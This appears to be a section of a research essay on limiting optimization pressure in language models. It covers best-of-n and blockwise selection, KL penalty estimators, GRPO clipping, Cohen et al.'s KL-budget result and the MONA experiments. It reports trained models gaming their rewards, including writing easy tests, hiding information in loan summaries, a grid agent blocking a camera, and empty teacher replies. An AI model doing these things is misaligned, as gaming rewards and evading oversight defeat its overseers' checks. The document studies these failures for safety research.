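Best-of-n sampling, the shortcut that keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ draws, applies its limit to a language model's whole answer. The known limits on its density ratio and KL divergence follow from a short calculation. Rank the base's answers from worst to best and let $t$ be the fraction that score below a given answer. The winner is in that lower fraction only if all $n$ draws are, which has probability $t^n$. The given answer is therefore $n\,t^{n-1}$ times as likely as under the base. This ratio approaches $n$ at the top of the ranking, and the average of its logarithm is

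$$\int_0^1 n\,t^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n\,t^{n-1}\big)\,dt=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With 16 answers, the largest ratio is 16 and the KL divergence is 1.84 nats. Tied scores can only lower these values.

True quality can fall as $n$ grows even when the ratio is limited. In the earlier example with three possible answers, the flawed reward model scores the worst answer highest, and the language model gives that answer 2% of the time. The average true quality is 0.74 for one draw and rises to 0.84 for the best of four. It then falls to 0.76 for the best of 16 and 0.47 for the best of 100, because larger sets of draws are more likely to include the worst answer.

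*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) proves that this rise and fall is typical of a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n sampling, and suggests tuning the strength of selection to stop near the peak. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) also shows that best-of-n sampling can get worse with more draws. It proposes a sampling rule based on chi-squared divergence whose performance does not decline as computation increases. Both papers study a single choice among complete answers, so their results concern how strongly to select in one choice, not how the effects of selection compound over several.

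Divergence from the base distribution can grow very fast when a program selects an answer in parts. Suppose an answer has ten blocks of text, and a program draws 16 candidates for each block, keeps the best and moves on. The largest density ratio for the whole answer is then up to $16^{10}$, or about $10^{12}$, and the KL divergence is up to 18.4 nats. Choosing the best of 16 whole answers also takes 160 blocks, so selecting block by block optimizes much harder without generating any more text.

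The next table compares three ways of selecting. The gain is for ten rounds of the number-naming game, with one number per block. The last column is for a harmful pattern in which all ten blocks contain a particular phrase. The base includes the phrase in each block with probability 1/16, so it produces the complete pattern with probability about $9\times10^{-13}$. The scorer always ranks blocks or answers with the full pattern so far above the others.

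| Method | Largest ratio | Largest KL, in nats | Average gain | Chance of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 whole answers | 16 | 1.84 | 1.6 | $1.5\times10^{-11}$ |
| Best of 2 at each block | 1,024 | 1.93 | 1.7 | $7\times10^{-10}$ |
| Best of 16 at each block | $1.1\times10^{12}$ | 18.4 | 4.4 | 0.012 |

The first two methods have almost the same gain and KL divergence, but the second makes the harmful pattern 46 times as likely as the first does. A graph of reward against KL divergence, the usual way to compare such methods, would not show this difference.

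*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal et al., 2024) introduces a blockwise method and compares it with selection among whole answers and control of each token. A separate model, the prefix scorer, predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. Blockwise selection, which the paper describes as a bridge between the other two approaches, can reach a given reward with fewer candidates at a time than best-of-n sampling on whole answers. The paper uses KL divergence to measure how far each method departs from the base model, so its results provide little evidence about rare patterns across blocks.

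The prefix scorer also introduces an error by predicting the reward as if the original model would finish the answer, although the program will keep selecting among later blocks. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the general point that an agent that will also optimize later usually cannot use the average outcome of ordinary sampling as the value it needs.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that, under a KL penalty, the identity behind the exponential rule can be used to calculate the loss from such a mistake. In the train-and-plane example, software that values the train and the plane by the clerk's averages loses about 0.29 euros out of a possible 19.1. This loss is small, but each further choice can add to it.

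### What token-by-token penalties enforce

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning usually have the model write several answers, score them, and adjust it to make the better ones more likely. The intended KL penalty covers the whole answer. There are too many possible answers to compute it exactly, so training programs estimate it from the tokens in the sampled ones. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that, without discounting, a correct penalty at each token is equivalent to a penalty on complete trajectories, which follows from the chain rule. But several common implementations do not apply the correct penalty.

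*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared two estimates of KL divergence, K1 and K3. If $r$ is the original model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, K1 is $-\ln r$ and K3 is $r-1-\ln r$. Both equal the KL divergence on average. Training can subtract either one from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training directly adjusts the model to reduce.

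| Estimate and place | Correct penalty for the whole answer? | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | yes | stable |
| K1 in the loss | no | unstable |
| K3 in the reward | no | collapse |
| K3 in the loss | no | stable |

An estimate of the KL penalty can be correct on average and still push the model in the wrong direction. This happens because changing the model also changes which answers it writes, and a program that differentiates only the estimate ignores this effect. With K1 in the loss, the resulting gradient averages to zero because the probabilities must still add up to 1. K1 then adds noise to training but applies no penalty, however large its weight.

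Shah and colleagues tested these choices by training two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems with answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Using K1 in the loss made training unstable at two of the four penalty weights for the smaller model and at three for the larger one. Configurations with the correct penalty were more accurate on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. Accuracy does not show how likely the trained models were to give rare, harmful answers.

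That matters for K3 in the loss, which training programs use widely. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that for a single choice it penalizes KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. It averages the logarithm of the ratio under the base instead of the agent. The best policy then gives each action a probability of

$$p(a)=\frac{\lambda\,b(a)}{c-u(a)},$$

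where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight and $c$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the ten itineraries and a weight of 10 euros, this policy picks the cheapest itinerary 74% of the time, compared with 63% under the intended penalty. It picks the most expensive one 1.1% of the time, compared with less than 0.01%.

The swapped penalty is also much worse at limiting rare disasters. In the earlier example, where the base causes a disaster with probability one in a million, a limit of 1 nat on the swapped divergence lets the agent cause it with probability 63%, compared with 9.5% for the same limit on the intended divergence. The swapped divergence is an average under the base, which almost never causes the disaster, so how often the agent causes it has little effect on that average. Training can remain stable throughout, as it did in the experiments.

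### When a token leads to later ones

Even a correct penalty on each token can differ from a penalty on the whole answer. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) compares the two. With a whole-answer penalty, each token's penalty includes its own log ratio and those of all later tokens, while a token-level penalty includes only its own. Tang and Munos conclude that token-level losses capture at best part of the effect that training should account for.

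In the train-and-plane example, the software's hotel choices differ from the clerk's much more after the train than after the plane. The whole-trip penalty includes this difference, and the software takes the train 60% of the time. If the penalty on the first choice leaves out the second, the software still chooses hotels correctly but takes the train two-thirds of the time, and its KL divergence from the clerk over the whole trip rises from 0.249 to 0.305 nats.

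The agent more often enters situations where it will later depart further from the base, and a longer answer gives it more opportunities to enter them. Token-level penalties limit this compounding, but less than their weight suggests.

Another mismatch arises when one version of the model writes the answers and a later version learns from them. A token that the later version writes twice as often as the earlier one should count twice in the KL estimate. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO, a widely used algorithm that puts K3 in the loss, leaves out this correction, and they derive a version that includes it.

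GRPO also uses clipping to discourage large changes to a token's probability in each update. A typical setting removes the incentive to raise a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its value in the model that wrote the answer. This resembles a per-step cutoff of 0.83 (1/1.2). If every token in a 1,000-token answer reached that ratio, the whole answer would become about $10^{79}$ times as likely. The true factor is usually far smaller because the model was already nearly certain of many tokens. Clipping is meant to keep training stable, and it does not usefully limit how much more likely a whole answer can become. Even a single token's ratio can exceed 1.2, because updates that favour other tokens can still raise it.

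Clipping also limits change from a recent version of the model rather than from the trusted original, so successive updates can carry the model further from the original. A KL penalty has the same weakness if developers replace its reference model during training. Zhang and colleagues do this periodically so that the model can move well away from its starting point. The model trained with their best method scored 52% on a difficult mathematics test, compared with 47% for the version trained by the model's original developer.

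If each round of training reaches the best policy for its penalty, two rounds with a weight of 10 euros produce the same policy as one round with a weight of 5 euros. In the booking example, the probability of the cheapest itinerary rises from 63% after one round to 86% after two and above 99.99% after ten. Although the penalty weight is the same in every round, repeated rounds approach maximization. This is another form of the naive planner's mistake, with a new allowance for each round of training instead of each step of a task.

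Developers have also dropped the original reference. In a lecture from his course on training with human feedback, Lambert notes that reasoning models were often trained without the KL penalty to help them learn. Limits are returning as models use more tools, but they restrict drift from the distribution that produced the training samples, not from the original reference. A designer who wants the safety guarantee has to keep a trusted base throughout training, even if a moving reference gives better scores.

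Two training methods can produce the same KL divergence and still differ in how well they resist errors in the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two methods for training a small language model to summarize texts. At the same KL divergence from the original model, the reward model remained more accurate on summaries produced by one method than on those produced by the other. Stricter settings of the better method improved this accuracy further, but settings that were too strict produced summaries that won fewer comparisons.

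### A small budget for a long conversation

Michael Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, study a problem that remains even if the penalty correctly covers the entire sequence. The problem arises when the base predicts what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor is uncertain, so it gives some probability to many simple patterns of behaviour, including ones the person would never follow.

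Suppose a model imitates a teacher and assigns a probability of 0.001 to the teacher staying silent for the rest of a conversation. An agent that always stays silent then has a KL divergence from the model of at most $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9 nats, whether the conversation has ten turns or ten thousand. The first silent turns add to the divergence, but after a few of them the model assigns a high probability to more silence, so each further silent turn adds almost nothing.

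Cohen and colleagues prove a more general version using algorithmic information theory, which measures the length of a pattern's shortest description. After something unprecedented happens, an agent can switch to a simple, high-reward policy while adding little to the total KL divergence. In a long episode, the average KL divergence per token can be tiny even though the agent's behaviour has changed completely.

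Their experiment trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. The KL limit applied to the whole conversation. The trained teacher often gave empty replies, a simple pattern that had nonzero probability under the original model. Its behavior changed more in longer conversations with the same total KL budget. The researchers present this only as evidence that the theory may matter in practice, because the model was too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

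A single limit applies to the whole conversation here, so the failure does not come from compounding separate cutoffs. It happens because the base makes a long, harmful sequence too likely for the limit to prevent. In this example, a quantilizer over whole conversations with a cutoff of 0.01 limits the probability of permanent silence to 10%, but with a cutoff of 0.001 it could stay silent every time. Limiting max divergence therefore protects against harmful events only to the extent that the base makes them rare, and a base that learned from limited data may not make them rare enough.

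Cohen and colleagues propose a different base that gives less weight to actions when there is uncertainty about whether the trusted person would take them. They sum up the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The proposal is theoretical. It would make the agent ask for help or hold back more often in new situations.

### Removing the incentive to plan ahead

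Farquhar and colleagues (2025) take almost the opposite approach in *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. They train an agent to optimize each step separately, with no credit for later rewards. To keep the agent useful, an overseer scores each step by how promising it looks as part of a longer task. The agent learns from the overseer's foresight but has no reason to set up a later reward that the overseer does not foresee.

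In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary training rewards the model if the program passes the tests, so the model learns to write easy tests. With MONA, the reward for the first step depends only on the overseer's approval of the tests, so the model gains nothing by making the second step easier. The limit applies to each complete output, which may be many tokens long.

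In another experiment, a model summarizes a loan application and then decides on the loan. Ordinary training teaches it to hide information in the summary that later helps it match a biased standard. In a third, an agent on a grid learns to block a camera so it can push more boxes into a hole than its designers want. MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three settings without the overseer having to recognize it.

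These results support Taylor's intuition that optimizing steps independently is much safer if the agent does not look ahead. However, they cover only the harm that planning causes. MONA does not cap density ratios, so within one step the agent can optimize the approval score as hard as training allows. If the overseer makes the same mistake about every step, the errors can still add up, as they did when the cheapest itinerary was the worst choice for all five colleagues.

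A designer could combine the two methods by quantilizing each step on the overseer's approval. The ratios for each step would still multiply across the whole sequence, but the agent would have no incentive to arrange its steps into a particular harmful pattern. How safe this is depends on whether the steps in such a pattern get high approval scores. None of the three experiments was designed to test that.

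### Tests that are missing

None of these studies applies the same cutoff to actions, blocks and whole episodes while keeping the base and hidden cost the same. Carey applied a cutoff only to whole episodes, and Kolb's team compared two kinds of soft optimizer rather than two places to apply a cutoff. Mudgal and colleagues varied the size of the unit but measured change by KL divergence. A useful experiment would measure the average true reward and count rare harmful combinations.

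The studies also do not test dynamic consistency directly. They measure what a trained agent does, but they do not record the plan it would have chosen at the start or check whether it follows that plan after recalculating. The booking example with two travel agencies would be a simple test, since starting again with a fresh cutoff should turn an average saving of 1 euro into a loss of 1 euro.

A second test could split the choice among 64 options into six yes/no questions and check that this changes the behaviour of a per-step quantilizer but not of a KL-penalized agent. Small language models suit both tests because their probabilities are available for every token. Researchers could then see whether training errors matter more than the differences between the rules.

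Testing whether agents can be money-pumped requires a separate experiment, in which an agent makes a choice of its own and then meets a trader. The voucher example would suit this. Testing agents on offers absent from training would show whether they had learned to track an allowance or had only memorized which offers to refuse.
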